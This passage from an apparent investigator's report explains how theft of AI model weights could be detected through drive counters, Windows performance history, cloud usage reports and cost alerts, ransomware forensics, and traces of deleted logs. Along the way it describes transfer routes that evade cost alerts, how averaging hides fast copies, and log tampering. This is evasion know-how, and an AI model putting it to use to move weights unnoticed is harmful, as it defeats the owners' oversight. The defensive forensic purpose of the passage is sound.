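Solid-state drives that use NVMe, the usual connection in modern servers, keep a lifetime total of the data read from them. The total is in units of 512,000 bytes, so reading a terabyte adds about 1.95 million units, divided among the drives that held the weights. Neither reinstalling the operating system nor any standard command resets it. However, the total doesn't show when the data was read. A drive that had read 5,000 TB before the theft would show 5,001 TB afterward, which proves nothing unless somebody noted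 the earlier figure. If a maintenance program recorded the total on Friday and the investigator reads it on Sunday, the difference is the amount read in between.

### Windows servers

Whole-machine measurements matter more on Windows Server because SRUM doesn't record each program's network traffic there. System Insights, a feature that forecasts when a server will need more capacity, can supply these measurements. According to Microsoft's *System Insights data sources*, it collects the bytes each network adapter sends per second and keeps hourly averages for a year. If a 13-minute theft of a terabyte fell within one hour, that hour's average would be 278 MB/s, and multiplying by 3,600 seconds would give the full terabyte.

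System Insights is seriously limited as evidence because an administrator has to install it, and an intruder with administrator rights could delete its data, which is all stored on the server, according to Microsoft's *System Insights overview*. The documentation covers Windows Server 2019 and 2022, and *Deprecated features* does not list it among the features Microsoft has removed or stopped developing.

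The standard measurements don't include disk reads, but they include the space in use on each volume at the end of every hour. If the thief compressed the weights to 144 GB and left the file on the disk for a few hours, the space in use would rise by 144 GB and then fall. It would not change this way if the thief sent the weights without making a local copy.

Storage Spaces Direct records much more by default on Windows Server 2019 and later. According to Microsoft's *Performance history*, it collects measurements for servers, network adapters, drives and virtual machines, and stores them on a 10 GB volume shared by the cluster, the whole group of servers. The measurements would survive the loss of a single server, but an intruder who administers the cluster can delete them with one command, so they're not fully off-host records.

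Microsoft's *Performance history for drives* adds that Windows measures activity over each whole interval, so a short burst can't fall between two measurements. If a drive does nothing for nine seconds and completes 30 operations in the tenth, the record shows three operations per second. This part of the history excludes the drives that Windows starts from, so it would hold no trace of weights being read from one.

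### How averaging hides a fast copy

Storage Spaces Direct saves space by merging its measurements into longer intervals as they age. The next table shows the highest figure that three one-terabyte copies would add to the cluster's read speed if each began at 03:03.

| Interval | Kept for | 13-minute copy | 22-hour copy | 30-day copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 hour | 1,250 MB/s | 12.5 MB/s | 0.39 MB/s |
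| 5 minutes | 25 hours | 1,250 MB/s | 12.5 MB/s | 0.39 MB/s |
| 15 minutes | 8 days | 1,000 MB/s | 12.5 MB/s | 0.39 MB/s |
| 1 hour | 35 days | 278 MB/s | 12.5 MB/s | 0.39 MB/s |
| 1 day | 400 days | 11.6 MB/s | 10.9 MB/s | 0.39 MB/s |

sysstat's ten-minute samples fall between the 5-minute and 15-minute rows. The 13-minute copy would produce one sample with an average of 875 MB/s and another with 792 MB/s.

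After 35 days, the 13-minute and 22-hour copies look almost the same. The amount of data can still be calculated from the average, because 11.6 MB/s over a full day is 1 TB. But the time of the copy is lost, so the investigator no longer knows which minutes of flow records or login records to examine.

Whether 11.6 MB/s stands out depends on what else the equipment was doing. If a developer starts 50 copies of the model in a week, as in the earlier example, the storage system reads about 83 MB/s on average. The theft would raise one day's average by 14%, as much as one more routine start would. On an inference server that normally sends 30 GB a day, or 0.35 MB/s, the same theft would multiply the day's outgoing traffic by more than 30.

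The 30-day copy adds less than 0.5% to the storage system's reads, so it is easy to miss there at any interval. However, it would more than double the inference server's outgoing traffic. An investigator looking for a slow theft should therefore start with the outgoing traffic of machines that normally send little.

When Storage Spaces Direct merges its measurements into an average, it leaves out missing ones instead of counting them as zero. If an intruder stopped the collection for the 13 minutes of the theft and then restarted it, the daily average would look normal, with no dip. The finer measurements might reveal the gap, but only until they expire.

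Prometheus keeps every measurement for 15 days and then deletes it, rather than averaging old data. System Insights lets an administrator add counters, which it saves every 15 minutes and keeps for three months. It can save the maximum or the sum for each interval instead of the average. A saved maximum would still show that a burst occurred, but not how long it lasted.

### From a number of bytes to a theft

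These counters rarely identify a user, a file or a destination. Storage Spaces Direct comes closest because it records the data read from each virtual disk, according to Microsoft's *Performance history for VHDs*, which can lead an investigator to one virtual machine. A sample script in Microsoft's *Scripting with PowerShell and Storage Spaces Direct performance history* finds the ten virtual machines that currently have the most storage activity. An investigator could adapt it to rank the machines by data read during the suspected theft, but the result would not show who was logged in.

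Comparing two counters on the same machine can rule out some innocent explanations. Suppose the inference server's disks read 1 TB between 03:03 and 03:16, and its network adapter sent 1 TB over the same period. Starting the model would explain the disk reads but not the network traffic, because the weights would go to the server's own accelerators. A backup, or an administrator copying the model to another server, would explain both. The investigator would need to check the backup schedule and then use flow records to find the destination.

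If the server sent much less data than it read, heavy use of its processors or accelerators between the read and the transfer would suggest that the thief compressed the weights, particularly if the inference service was not handling more requests than usual.

### Investigations that began with an operational alert

Few published investigations appear to have used throughput measurements to establish a theft. The closest documented case involves disk space. InfoTrax, a Utah company that maintained websites and consumer data for its clients, settled with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2019. The FTC alleged in *Utah company settles FTC allegations it failed to safeguard consumer data* (2019) that an intruder entered InfoTrax's systems more than 20 times from May 2014 and gained access to the personal information of about a million people in March 2016.

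InfoTrax noticed a 22-month-old intrusion only when it received alerts that a server had reached its maximum capacity. According to the FTC's complaint, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Utah Company and Its Former CEO Settle with FTC*, the intruder had created a data archive that filled the disk. These ordinary capacity alerts exposed the intrusion because the intruder was careless about the archive's size, and a thief who streamed model weights straight out would not fill a disk.

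The 2018 theft of patient records from SingHealth, a public healthcare group in Singapore, may be a related case. barnoldlaw (2019), a legal blog, quotes an official account in which a database administrator noticed suspicious queries on 4 July 2018 and worked with colleagues to stop them. The passage doesn't specify whether the database load or the queries themselves alerted the administrator. Later that year, the agency that ran the system announced a tool that monitors database activity and can block queries, according to the Ministry of Health's *Ministerial Statement on the Committee of Inquiry into the Cyber-Attack*. Because such a tool works with individual queries, it can distinguish a theft from a busy day, which a throughput counter can't.

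## Would a large theft show on the cloud bill?

Throughput counters rarely show where data went, and many of them expire within weeks. If the weights are in a public cloud, the provider separately measures outgoing data for billing. It keeps this count on its own systems, so an intruder who controls a customer's server, or even the whole account, can't change it.

### How a provider counts outgoing data

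The three largest providers charge nothing for data that arrives from the internet, but they charge for most of the data that leaves. The price depends on where the data goes, so AWS sorts S3's traffic into usage types and counts the gigabytes in each type every hour. These are the main ones for data leaving S3 (a region is a group of AWS data centres in one area):

| Usage type | Where the data went |
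|---|---|
| DataTransfer-Out-Bytes | The internet |
| C3DataTransfer-Out-Bytes | A virtual machine in the same region |
| DataTransfer-Regional-Bytes | Other AWS resources in the same region |
| AWS-Out-Bytes, with the codes of both regions | Another AWS region |
| CloudFront-Out-Bytes | CloudFront, the AWS network that delivers web content |

Customers can download the counts as a usage report. According to AWS, each row gives the operation, the usage type, the name of the bucket (a storage area in S3), the start and end of the period, and the quantity.

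If an intruder with a stolen cloud password downloaded the one-terabyte example straight from a bucket at 100 Mbit/s, starting at 03:03 on Saturday, the report would contain 23 hourly rows for DataTransfer-Out-Bytes. The first would show about 43 GB, the next 21 would show 45 GB each, and the last about 12 GB. If the same download took 13 minutes, it would appear as one row of 1 TB.

The report also counts requests, which hints at the kind of file. If 100 read requests account for the terabyte, they averaged 10 GB each, which suggests large weight files rather than office documents. A high number of requests doesn't rule out weights, though, because some programs request a large file in many pieces. AWS's *Understand Amazon S3 data transfer costs by classifying requests with Amazon Athena* says that the report can't directly show who requested which files.

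### What the theft would cost

Moving a terabyte out of a cloud is cheap. DigitalOcean's *Understanding AWS's Egress Costs* lists the price of sending data from S3 to the internet as $0.09 per GB for the first 10 TB a month, falling to $0.05 above 150 TB. DigitalOcean competes with AWS and has a reason to make it look expensive, but CloudZero, which sells cloud cost-tracking software, gives the same $0.09 for most US regions. Microsoft's *Bandwidth pricing* lists $0.087 per GB for the first paid band in North America and Europe. Google Cloud's *All networking pricing* lists $0.12 per GiB (1.074 GB) for its default service to most destinations.

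| Size of the copy | AWS, first 10 TB | AWS, above 150 TB | Google Cloud, first band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | $90 | $50 | $112 |
| 144 GB | $13 | $7.20 | $16 |
| 62.5 GB | $5.63 | $3.13 | $7 |

The smallest copy might cost nothing, because AWS and Microsoft don't charge for the first 100 GB a month. The price also varies by region. CloudZero lists $0.154 per GB for AWS in Cape Town, where sending the full terabyte would cost $154.

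A large developer would hardly notice these amounts. The text service described earlier sends its users 3 TB a day, or 90 TB in a 30-day month. Sending that much costs about $7,000 at Microsoft's list prices, and a stolen terabyte would add $70, or 1%. Computing usually costs an AI developer far more than data transfer. If the developer's whole cloud bill were $10 million a month, the theft would add 0.0007%.

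### Whether a cost alert would go off

Providers offer software that warns customers when spending rises unexpectedly above its usual level. AWS has turned this on automatically for customers who began using Cost Explorer, its tool for viewing costs, on or after 27 March 2023. According to AWS's *New Cost Explorer users now get Cost Anomaly Detection by default* (2023), the default setting sends an email only if the unexpected cost is above $100 and exceeds 40% of expected spending. *AWS Cost Management*, a guide on AWS's support site, re:Post, still gives the same thresholds.

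At $0.09 per GB, the one-terabyte copy costs $90, so it would not trigger the default alert even in an account that normally spends nothing. The same model stored as 16-bit numbers takes up 2 TB, so copying it would cost $180 and pass the first threshold. But if the developer normally spends $1,000 a day on S3, the increase also has to exceed $400, which would require sending more than 4.4 TB in a day.

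The software may detect smaller changes without sending an email. Classmethod's *What AWS Cost Anomaly Detection is good at* describes a test in which the alert threshold was $20, but the software detected unexpected costs of only $4 to $5 a day. An investigator should look through the list of detected anomalies and not rely on the emails. A terabyte sent evenly over 30 days costs $3 a day, which might stand out in a quiet account but not in a busy one.

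Google and Microsoft set their alerts differently:

- Google chooses thresholds from the customer's own usage and by default emails billing administrators about every anomaly, according to Google Cloud's *View and manage cost anomalies*. It can report anomalies for each project (a group of cloud resources), so $112 is more likely to stand out in a small project than in the company's total.
- Microsoft compares each day's total cost for a subscription, its billing unit, with a forecast based on the previous 60 days, according to Microsoft's *Azure Cost Management and Billing updates February 2022* (2022). Customers who want an email have to create the alert themselves, as a later update from Microsoft (2022) explains.

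Even an alert that works will probably arrive after a fast theft has ended. AWS checks for anomalies about three times a day, using data up to 24 hours old, and Google reports ordinary anomalies the next day. Of the three one-terabyte thefts, only the 30-day copy would still be in progress when an alert arrived, and it adds the least to each day's bill.

An intruder with the right permissions can also turn the alerts off. AWS lets customers delete the monitors or opt out altogether, and Google lets billing administrators change the thresholds. Root access to an inference server doesn't normally include these permissions, but a stolen administrator account might.

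### Why stolen computing power is easier to notice

Some intruders break into cloud accounts to use the computing power, for example to mine cryptocurrency or run AI models at the victim's expense. Unlike copying files, this can become expensive within hours. If a server with eight accelerators costs $50 an hour (an assumed price), an intruder who starts 100 of them adds $120,000 to the bill in a day. That is more than 1,300 times the charge for sending the one-terabyte example out of AWS.

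Providers have designed their fastest alerts for this kind of spending. Google can warn of unusual costs on its Gemini API and Vertex AI services within 20 to 40 minutes, which Google Cloud says can help detect fraud or abuse. An intruder who runs up a bill on one of these services could set off an alert within the hour, while one who copies weights out of storage wouldn't set one off until the next day at the earliest. AWS's anomaly detection doesn't cover other companies' models on its Bedrock service, such as Claude, so AWS recommends setting a separate budget alert for those.

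There appears to be no published case in which a data-transfer charge was the first sign of data theft. AWS says its alerts have helped many customers catch unintended spending, but the announcement doesn't describe an intrusion. Companies rarely publish how they discovered a break-in, so a case may have gone unreported, though data-transfer prices make one unlikely.

A thief who rents a server in the victim's account to compress the weights could add a charge large enough to reveal the theft. Ten hours on the $50-an-hour server would cost $500, while sending the resulting 144 GB would cost $13, too little to reveal the theft.

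### Transfers with no internet charge

Cost alerts can't detect a transfer that costs nothing, and several routes out of an account are free or nearly free. Most of them leave some other record:

| Route | Charge to the developer | Record it should leave |
|---|---|---|
| S3 to a server in the same region | None | Bytes counted under a same-region usage type |
| S3 to another customer's account in the same region | None | The same |
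| S3 to the internet through CloudFront | None for the first 1 TB a month | Bytes counted under CloudFront-Out-Bytes |
| Google Cloud server to Google Drive | None | Cloud flow logs, if the developer turned them on |
| Disk snapshot shared with another account | None for the sharing | The permission change, in the provider's log of administrative actions |
| Private link to another network | A processing fee or a reduced rate | A separate line on the bill |

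The most useful route for a thief is probably to transfer the weights to another customer's account. AWS's *How do I identify data transfer costs in Amazon S3?* confirms that sending data to a different AWS account in the same region is free. The thief can then send the weights from the second account to the internet, and the charge appears on that account's bill, which the developer would probably need a court order to see.

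The developer's own usage report would still count the terabyte, but the usage types don't distinguish between the developer's servers and someone else's, so the theft would look like a routine start of the model. S3's access logs could identify the account that made the requests, but only for requests made after the customer switched logging on.

Google, by contrast, charges internet rates when a server uses a public address to send data to a server on another customer's network, even if both are in the same building. But sending data to most of its cloud services in the same region is free, and its price list makes no exception for storage that belongs to another customer. Sending data to Google Drive is also free, and rclone can upload to it.

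S3 can send data to CloudFront without charge, and AWS gives each customer 1 TB a month of free transfer from CloudFront to the internet, which is about the size of the one-terabyte example. A developer who doesn't otherwise use CloudFront could therefore have the whole model stolen without paying for the transfer. However, the terabyte would stand out clearly under CloudFront-Out-Bytes in the usage report, because the normal figure would be zero.

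A thief could share a snapshot of a virtual machine's disk with their own AWS account, which then makes its own copy. AWS's transfer rules don't mention snapshot sharing, but sharing only gives the other account permission to use the snapshot, so that step sends no data out of the developer's network. The developer's flow records and transfer counts would show nothing unusual, and the permission change may be the only trace.

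Private links carry small fees. AWS charges for data that passes through its PrivateLink connections and NAT gateways, even when the underlying transfer is free. Google charges about $0.01 per GiB for a private connection to a service on another network, or about $9 for a terabyte. Google Cloud's *Network Connectivity pricing* lists an hourly charge and a discounted data rate for direct lines to a customer's own building. These fees show an investigator which gateway or link the data passed through.

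Fee waivers for large transfers can also hide a theft. AWS and Microsoft offer free transfers to customers moving their data to another provider. During such a move, a stolen terabyte would be a small part of a large planned transfer, and the developer might receive a credit for it.

### Using the bill after a theft

Bills are more useful to an investigator who already suspects a theft and wants to know how much data left the account. The price doesn't matter at that stage, because the usage report counts gigabytes whether or not AWS charged for them.

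The investigator may have to wait for complete figures, because AWS's cost data can be up to 24 hours late. AWS also updates its more detailed Cost and Usage Report at least once a day until the month's charges are final. An investigator who arrives on Sunday afternoon, half a day after the copying finished, should download the figures again on Monday.

The amount of detail also depends on when the investigator looks. Cost Explorer shows daily figures for up to 14 months, but AWS keeps hourly figures for only 14 days, and only for customers who asked for them. After 14 days, the 22-hour copy would appear only as 943 GB on Saturday and 57 GB on Sunday.

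Hourly figures last longer if the customer has set up a Cost and Usage Report. The report can include an identifier for each resource, and AWS says the customer can keep it for as long as they pay to store it. AWS's *COST03-BP01 Configure detailed information sources* recommends a newer version, CUR 2.0, which holds the same information. But AWS delivers these reports to the customer's S3 bucket, where an intruder with administrator rights could delete or edit them. If a report disagrees with the figures in Cost Explorer, the investigator should trust Cost Explorer, because AWS produces those figures from its own data.

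Usage reports are especially useful for confirming a theft from a bucket that holds only model weights. AWS counts routine loading of the model onto servers in the same region under a different usage type. The bucket's normal traffic to the internet may be zero, so 1 TB under DataTransfer-Out-Bytes would need an explanation even if it cost only $90.

If the thief copied the weights to a cloud server first, the bucket's report would show 1 TB sent within the region. The server's outgoing traffic would be in a separate row, under the virtual machine service, and might be only 144 GB if the thief compressed the weights on the server.

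A low total can also rule out some kinds of theft. If a bucket sent out only 400 GB in September under all usage types, nobody could have copied the full terabyte from it that month. Compression doesn't change this if the thief had to read all the weights out of the bucket before compressing them. The thief could still have taken the weights from a server that had loaded the model in August, or shared a snapshot of that server's disk.

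The bill can show slightly more data than the thief received. If a download stops early, AWS may bill for data that it sent but that never arrived. A total of 1.05 TB could therefore be one complete 1 TB copy plus some failed attempts. A Google bill would show one terabyte as 931 GiB, and an investigator who overlooked the unit might think that 7% of the data was missing.

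## How do ransomware investigators work out what was stolen?

Investigators can tell from a bill or a flow record that a terabyte left a network, but not what was in it. They regularly face this problem in ransomware cases, where criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand money to unlock them. Most ransomware groups now also steal data before encrypting it and threaten to publish it, a tactic known as double extortion.

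The tactic spread in 2020 and 2021. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, says it was effective partly because victims doubted that they could work out what the intruders had taken (*Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite*, 2026). Google's consultants suspected data theft in 77% of the ransomware intrusions they investigated in 2025, up from 57% in 2024 (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, *Ransomware Under Pressure*, 2026). Some criminals have stopped encrypting altogether. A Google analyst told CyberScoop that incidents involving only data theft and extortion grew from around 2% of financially motivated cases in 2020 to more than 15% in 2025.

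What the intruders took determines what the victim has to do next. IBM, whose X-Force team investigates break-ins, says this affects decisions about legal duties, mandatory reports, risks to customers and ransom negotiations. A company that can't find out what was stolen may have to assume the intruders copied everything they could reach.

Victims who pay a ransom still need to know what was stolen. When police took down the LockBit group in February 2024, they discovered that it had kept data it had promised to delete, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Extortion-Only Attacks Increase, With Data Theft Dominating Ransomware Claims* reports a finding by the insurer Resilience that 30–40% of its policyholders who paid to keep data from being leaked, sold or shared failed to prevent it. In the second quarter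 of 2026, only 15% of Coveware's clients paid when the criminals had stolen data without encrypting anything.

### Why the amount is easier to find than the contents

IBM says investigators can often tell how much data the intruders sent but not which files it came from. Windows can log every file that a program opens, but this logging is normally off because copying tens of thousands of files could create tens of thousands of log entries. IBM rarely finds it switched on at companies that haven't already suffered a large theft. Cloud services such as SharePoint log each download, but not what happens to the file afterwards.

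Without such a log, investigators usually work in this order:

1. Find the folder where the intruders gathered the files, and any archives they made there.
2. Identify the program that sent the data, and recover its settings.
3. Take byte counts from the host and the network.
4. Explain why the counts differ.
5. Compare the result with the attackers' file list, samples and claims.

### Finding the files the intruders gathered

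IBM demonstrated the first step with a simulated theft, in which an intruder copied 5,000 files from a company's shared folder, packed them into archives for upload and then deleted them. IBM's *Disk forensics to uncover exfiltrated file details* covers the disk search, and its *Memory forensics to uncover exfiltrated file details* covers the memory search.

| Where IBM looked | What it found | When this works |
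|---|---|---|
| The Master File Table, Windows' index of the files on a disk | About 2,000 of the 5,000 names, with dates | Until new files reuse the old entries |
| Small files stored inside that table | Output from the archive program 7-Zip, with file names, locations and sizes | Until new files reuse the old entries |
| Free space on the disk | Part of a list of copied files, with the address of the machine they came from | Until new data overwrites it or a solid-state drive erases it |
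| The file system's journals | File names and a history of file operations | Often for only a few days on a busy machine |
| Memory | More than 80,000 matches for relevant file names, some full paths and the archive's password | If somebody copies the memory early and before the machine is switched off |

If any of the 2,000 names belong to patient files, investigators can conclude that the theft involved patient records, but they can't rule it out if none do, because the other 3,000 files might include some. The 80,000 matches in memory are mostly repeats, averaging 16 per file, and IBM doesn't report how many different names they cover.

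The password could be the most valuable find, because if the archive also survives, the investigator can open it and read the exact list of files. IBM calls this the most accurate method. However, an archive of several hundred gigabytes is unlikely to survive deletion intact on a solid-state drive, so the investigator may have no archive to open.

Real cases can be much larger than this test. In a recent ransomware case, the intruders sent data from nearly two dozen machines directly to several cloud storage locations. IBM says this detailed analysis is justifiable for a few machines but becomes slow and expensive for many, unless investigators can automate it. Direct uploads may also leave no archive to find.

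An archive shows what the intruders prepared to take but doesn't prove that they took it. In the 2025 attack on Nevada's state government, intruders packed tens of thousands of sensitive files into a ZIP archive and split it into six parts. Barracuda's *Nevada ransomware attack offers lessons in statewide cyber resilience* (2025) says that investigators could not confirm that the archive had left the state's network, although the state had earlier suggested that some data might have. The official review counted 26,408 files accessed and 3,241 potentially exposed. One file contained a former employee's personal information, and the state notified that person. Outgoing byte counts can help in such a case. If no outside address received as much data as the six parts contained, the whole archive didn't leave over that network.

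### The transfer tool and its settings

Rclone appeared in about 28% of the data theft cases in Google's 2025 study, according to VPNCentral's *Google warns ransomware actors are shifting tactics as profits fall*. *Detecting Rclone* (Greetham, 2021) describes how the security company NCC Group was already finding it repeatedly in ransomware cases, often with an account at the storage service MEGA. In one case the intruder had renamed the program svchost.exe, after a part of Windows, and put it in C:\Windows.

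Rclone normally saves its settings for the destination in a file called rclone.conf in the user's home folder. NCC Group recovered one that contained the name of the service, the account's email address and a disguised form of its password. With the service and account name, the police can ask the storage company for its records. In NCC Group's cases, the intruders browsed the shared drives and then told rclone to copy a drive such as E:. An investigator who recovers that command knows which drive's files to list. CISA's advisory *Karakurt Data Extortion Group* mentions another useful file, filter.txt, which filtered rclone's copying by file extension.

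A tool that intruders leave behind isn't always the one they used to steal the data. Cyber Centaurs (2026), a US investigation company, reported finding scripts for Restic, a legitimate backup program, at one victim of the INC ransomware group, although the intruders had copied that victim's files another way. The scripts contained the address, access keys and password of the group's storage. The investigators used these to list what was stored there, and recovered data that the group had stolen from twelve other, unrelated organisations.

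Cyber Centaurs describes the search as forensic work rather than an intrusion. Other investigators should get legal advice before logging in to someone else's storage, even with a thief's password.

### Reconciling the byte counts

The next step is to compare how much data each record says was sent. In the following invented example, the records disagree although none of them is wrong. Intruders pack files from a company's shared drive into archives on workstation A and upload these with rclone. They also upload files from workstation B to the same address. At first, the investigator has these figures:

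| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Archives on workstation A | 300 GB |
| SRUM on workstation A, all programs | 417 GB sent |
| Firewall, all traffic to the intruders' address | 505 GB |
| Ransom note | 700 GB |

**Internal traffic.** SRUM shows 316 GB for rclone and 101 GB for Windows file sharing. The firewall has no record of the 101 GB because workstation A sent it to a server inside the company. The investigator can leave the 101 GB out of A's upload total but should check whether the data later left the company from that server.

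The firewall's total combines 320 GB from workstation A with 185 GB from workstation B. An investigator who examined only workstation A would have missed more than a third of the traffic.

For workstation A, SRUM's 316 GB and the firewall's 320 GB both include protocol overhead as well as the files. If overhead adds 1.4% to SRUM's figure and 2.7% to a firewall's, as estimated earlier, the files total about 312 GB by either measure (316 ÷ 1.014 or 320 ÷ 1.027). Dividing workstation B's 185 GB by 1.027 gives 180 GB.

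**Retries.** The archives total 300 GB, so 12 GB is still unexplained. If the firewall shows that a connection broke off after about 12 GB and a new one began straight afterwards, rclone probably sent that part twice. Otherwise the 12 GB could be an archive that the investigator hasn't found. For workstation A, the whole calculation is

content sent = bytes counted ÷ (1 + overhead) − data sent twice = 320 ÷ 1.027 − 12 ≈ 300 GB.

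The recovered 7-Zip output shows that the files in the archives totaled 500 GB before compression. Workstation B has no trace of an archive, so the 180 GB uploaded from it was probably uncompressed. The intruders therefore have 680 GB of files if the two uploads don't overlap, or 500 GB if everything from B was also in A's archives.

The 700 GB claimed in the ransom note is 39% more than the firewall recorded, but only 3% more than the 680 GB. A claim higher than every byte count may therefore be nearly true, because criminals can measure the files after unpacking them.

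Restic can widen this gap because it removes duplicates as well as compressing data. If ten employees each kept a copy of the same 1 GB video, Restic would send it roughly once, so the byte count would be about 1 GB even though the intruders could restore 10 GB of files.

Investigators can also have trouble separating the theft from the company's own traffic, as in the earlier example of backups in S3. PacketWatch's summary of Google's study lists Azure, AWS, Google Drive and OneDrive among the services that ransomware groups sent stolen data to.

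Network records don't show data that intruders physically take away. Coveware reports that members of the Silent Ransom group have posed as IT staff, walked into law offices and stolen files directly from the computers there.

In many ransomware cases, an investigator won't have the SRUM figure, because SRUM doesn't record each program's network traffic on Windows Server, and Greetham describes internal file servers with unrestricted internet access as common targets. The firewall's count is even more important in these cases.

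### What the attackers' claims are worth

Criminals have a reason to exaggerate how much they stole, since a larger theft is more frightening. CISA says that Karakurt sometimes claimed to have stolen far more data than the compromised machines could hold, or data that didn't belong to the victim. An investigator can check the claimed size by adding up the used space on every machine and shared drive that the intruders could reach. If the total is 400 GB, a claim that they stole 700 GB from those machines and drives is false.

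Claims of large thefts can still be true. In many cases, Karakurt used tools including rclone to take entire shared drives of more than 1 TB, so ordinary criminals have already carried out thefts at least as large as the one-terabyte example.

Other groups claim thefts that were small or never happened. CISA's *#StopRansomware*, a February 2025 advisory on the Ghost group, says that Ghost's ransom notes often threaten to sell stolen data, but that the group doesn't often take a significant amount. It puts the typical theft at "less than hundreds of gigabytes", which is too vague to test a particular claim. Sadayappan and colleagues saw criminals, including those behind Babuk 2.0, invent claims, exaggerate them and repost old ones. Few victims seem to publish both the claimed amount and the amount their investigators confirmed, so it is hard to say how much a typical claim is inflated.

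The evidence attackers provide matters more than how much data they claim to have stolen. Karakurt sent victims screenshots of folder listings or, in some cases, copies of stolen files. A listing shows only that the intruders saw the folder, so a copy of a private file is much better evidence of theft, although it doesn't establish who took the file or when. According to CISA, Karakurt sometimes extorted companies that another group had already attacked, probably using data it had bought or otherwise obtained. If the newest file in the samples is two years old, the data may come from an earlier theft.

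A victim who is negotiating can test a file list by choosing several files from it at random and asking for copies. If the criminals had only half the files on the list, their chance of producing all five randomly chosen files would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. The test works only if the victim chooses the files, because the criminals would choose ones they have.

Data may have been stolen even if it doesn't appear on a leak site. Sadayappan and colleagues explain that ransomware groups usually post only victims who refuse to negotiate or don't finish negotiating.

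### What changes when the target is model weights

The amount of data sent is more useful for identifying stolen weights than stolen office files because the owner knows the size of the weights in advance. In the invented ransomware case, the 505 GB could have contained almost anything on the shared drive. A complete copy of one terabyte of weights should appear as about 1.027 TB at the firewall and probably slightly less in SRUM. If both records match those figures and the sending machine had no other large files, the stolen data was most likely the weights.

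A low total is also more informative when the target is model weights. A criminal with 40% of a company's documents can still threaten to publish them, but a thief with 40 of the 100 weight files doesn't have a working model. The investigator has to rule out compression before relying on a low total. A program like 7-Zip would probably shrink trained weights much less than documents, because their bytes look fairly random, so the main concern is the stronger compression described earlier.

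An investigator also knows which file names to look for. On a Windows workstation that relayed the copy, searching the Master File Table and memory for 100 known names is quicker than working out which of thousands of documents matter. A typical Linux server has no Master File Table, but searching its memory for the names could still work. If a thief demanded a ransom for the weights and sent one file as a sample, the owner could immediately check whether it was genuine by comparing its hash with the original's.

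A spy would have no reason to send a sample or a ransom note, so the owner could not carry out the last step of the method and would not get the warning that starts an investigation. In the ransomware cases Greetham describes, the theft often happened days before the encryption, so many of the records were probably still available when the victim learned of the attack.

Spies usually remain undetected for longer. In *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Google's investigations in 2025, Kutscher (2026) gives the median time between break-in and discovery as 122 days for espionage and 14 days for all cases. If a spy copied the weights in the first week of a 122-day intrusion, any record of it in SRUM, which keeps 60 days of network data, or Prometheus, which keeps 15 days of data by default, would have expired long before anybody looked. Intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a program that gives them hidden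 access to network devices, went unnoticed for nearly 400 days. Kutscher warns that logs kept for the usual 90 days can't show how such an intrusion began.

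## Do attackers erase these records too, and does the erasure show?

An intruder who knows about a record can delete it long before it would expire. Incident reports often describe intruders clearing event logs and deleting shadow copies, but they mention tampering with Prefetch, SRUM and Amcache far less.

### What attackers remove

Event logs are the best-documented target. Shadow copies probably come next, because ransomware routinely deletes them. Attackers do this mainly because victims who can restore their files from a shadow copy have less need to pay, and the loss of evidence is a side effect. A thief who copies model weights and wants to stay unnoticed has no such reason to delete them. If every shadow copy is missing from a workstation whose files all still open normally, concealment is a more likely motive than it would be after a ransomware attack.

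NotPetya, malware that disabled computers around the world in 2017, cleared event logs and also deleted the change journal. The change journal is Windows' list of recent changes to the files on a volume, including deletions.

Nobody seems to have counted how often intruders delete Prefetch files, SRUM data or Amcache entries. MITRE's catalogue has separate headings for clearing event logs, clearing command history and changing file timestamps, but none for these three stores. Emptying the Prefetch folder would fall under file deletion, which also covers intruders deleting their own tools.

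Government advisories can't supply the figure either, because they are written to help companies detect and block attacks. They are also revised, so a count based on current versions would miss any methods removed in updates. In April 2025, for example, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) and its partners updated their advisory on the Rhysida ransomware and removed methods they considered outdated.

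The shortage of reports could mean that intruders rarely tamper with these stores, or that investigators didn't notice when they did, since a deleted Prefetch file can look much like one that never existed.

### What a deleted snapshot leaves behind

Deleting shadow copies does leave traces. A test in IoI Framework's *Volume Shadow Copy Complete Deletion* (2025), part of a public collection of tampering cases, shows which ones to look for. The testers made a snapshot on a virtual machine running Windows 10 Pro and then deleted all its shadow copies. They compared the Master File Table with the change journal and found that:

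1. The support files that Windows creates for snapshots were still in their usual folder.
2. The folders that, in IoI Framework's account, hold the snapshot data were missing from the Master File Table.
3. The change journal still had entries for those folders, including their deletion.

The IoI Framework's detection rule reports tampering only if the support files are present, the snapshot folders are missing, and the journal has entries for those folders. The support files show that the machine was set up to make snapshots, which rules out the simplest innocent explanation, that it never made any. The journal entries show that the missing folders once existed.

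The rule can't establish who deleted the snapshots, however, because Windows should leave much the same traces when it removes old ones itself. The test doesn't include a machine whose last snapshot had expired, so it can't show how often the rule would raise a false alarm.

The pattern of deletions may show whether they were tampering or routine. Suppose the workstation in the earlier example had weekly snapshots from 24 August, 31 August, 7 September and 14 September, and the change journal shows that all four disappeared within a second of each other on Wednesday 16 September. Expiry would have removed the oldest first and kept the two-day-old snapshot. An administrator or a cleaning program might still have deleted all four, but either should be easy to confirm.

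The investigator has to act quickly, because the change journal on a busy machine often covers only a few days. If the intruder deleted the journal too, a new one would begin abruptly, like a cleared event log.

### Other signs of erasure

The same approach works for other Windows records. Each row of the table below assumes the intruder removed the record on 16 September from a workstation installed in 2024.

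| What the intruder removed | What could remain | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| One entry in an event log | A gap in the entry numbers | A damaged log file |
| Rclone's rows in SRUM | Gaps in the row numbers, and rclone's path in the table of names | Windows deleted the rows because of their age |
| The whole SRUM database | A database file created on 16 September, with no earlier rows | Somebody repaired or reinstalled Windows |
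| Every Prefetch file | A nearly empty folder with nothing from before that day | A cleaning program emptied the folder |
| The rclone program itself | Entries in Shimcache or Amcache for a file that no longer exists | An employee deleted a tool after using it |

SRUM is hard to edit without leaving signs because Windows adds to it about once an hour. If the intruder deleted every row from the 22 hours of the theft, the investigator would see the gap. A sleeping machine would leave a similar gap, but if the Security log shows people logging in throughout those hours, sleep can't explain it.

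Deleting only rclone's rows avoids that gap but leaves smaller ones. Each row has a number, so removing one row from each hourly batch would break the sequence in more than 20 places. An investigator would need to check whether SRUM also skips numbers on an untouched machine before treating the gaps as evidence of deletion.

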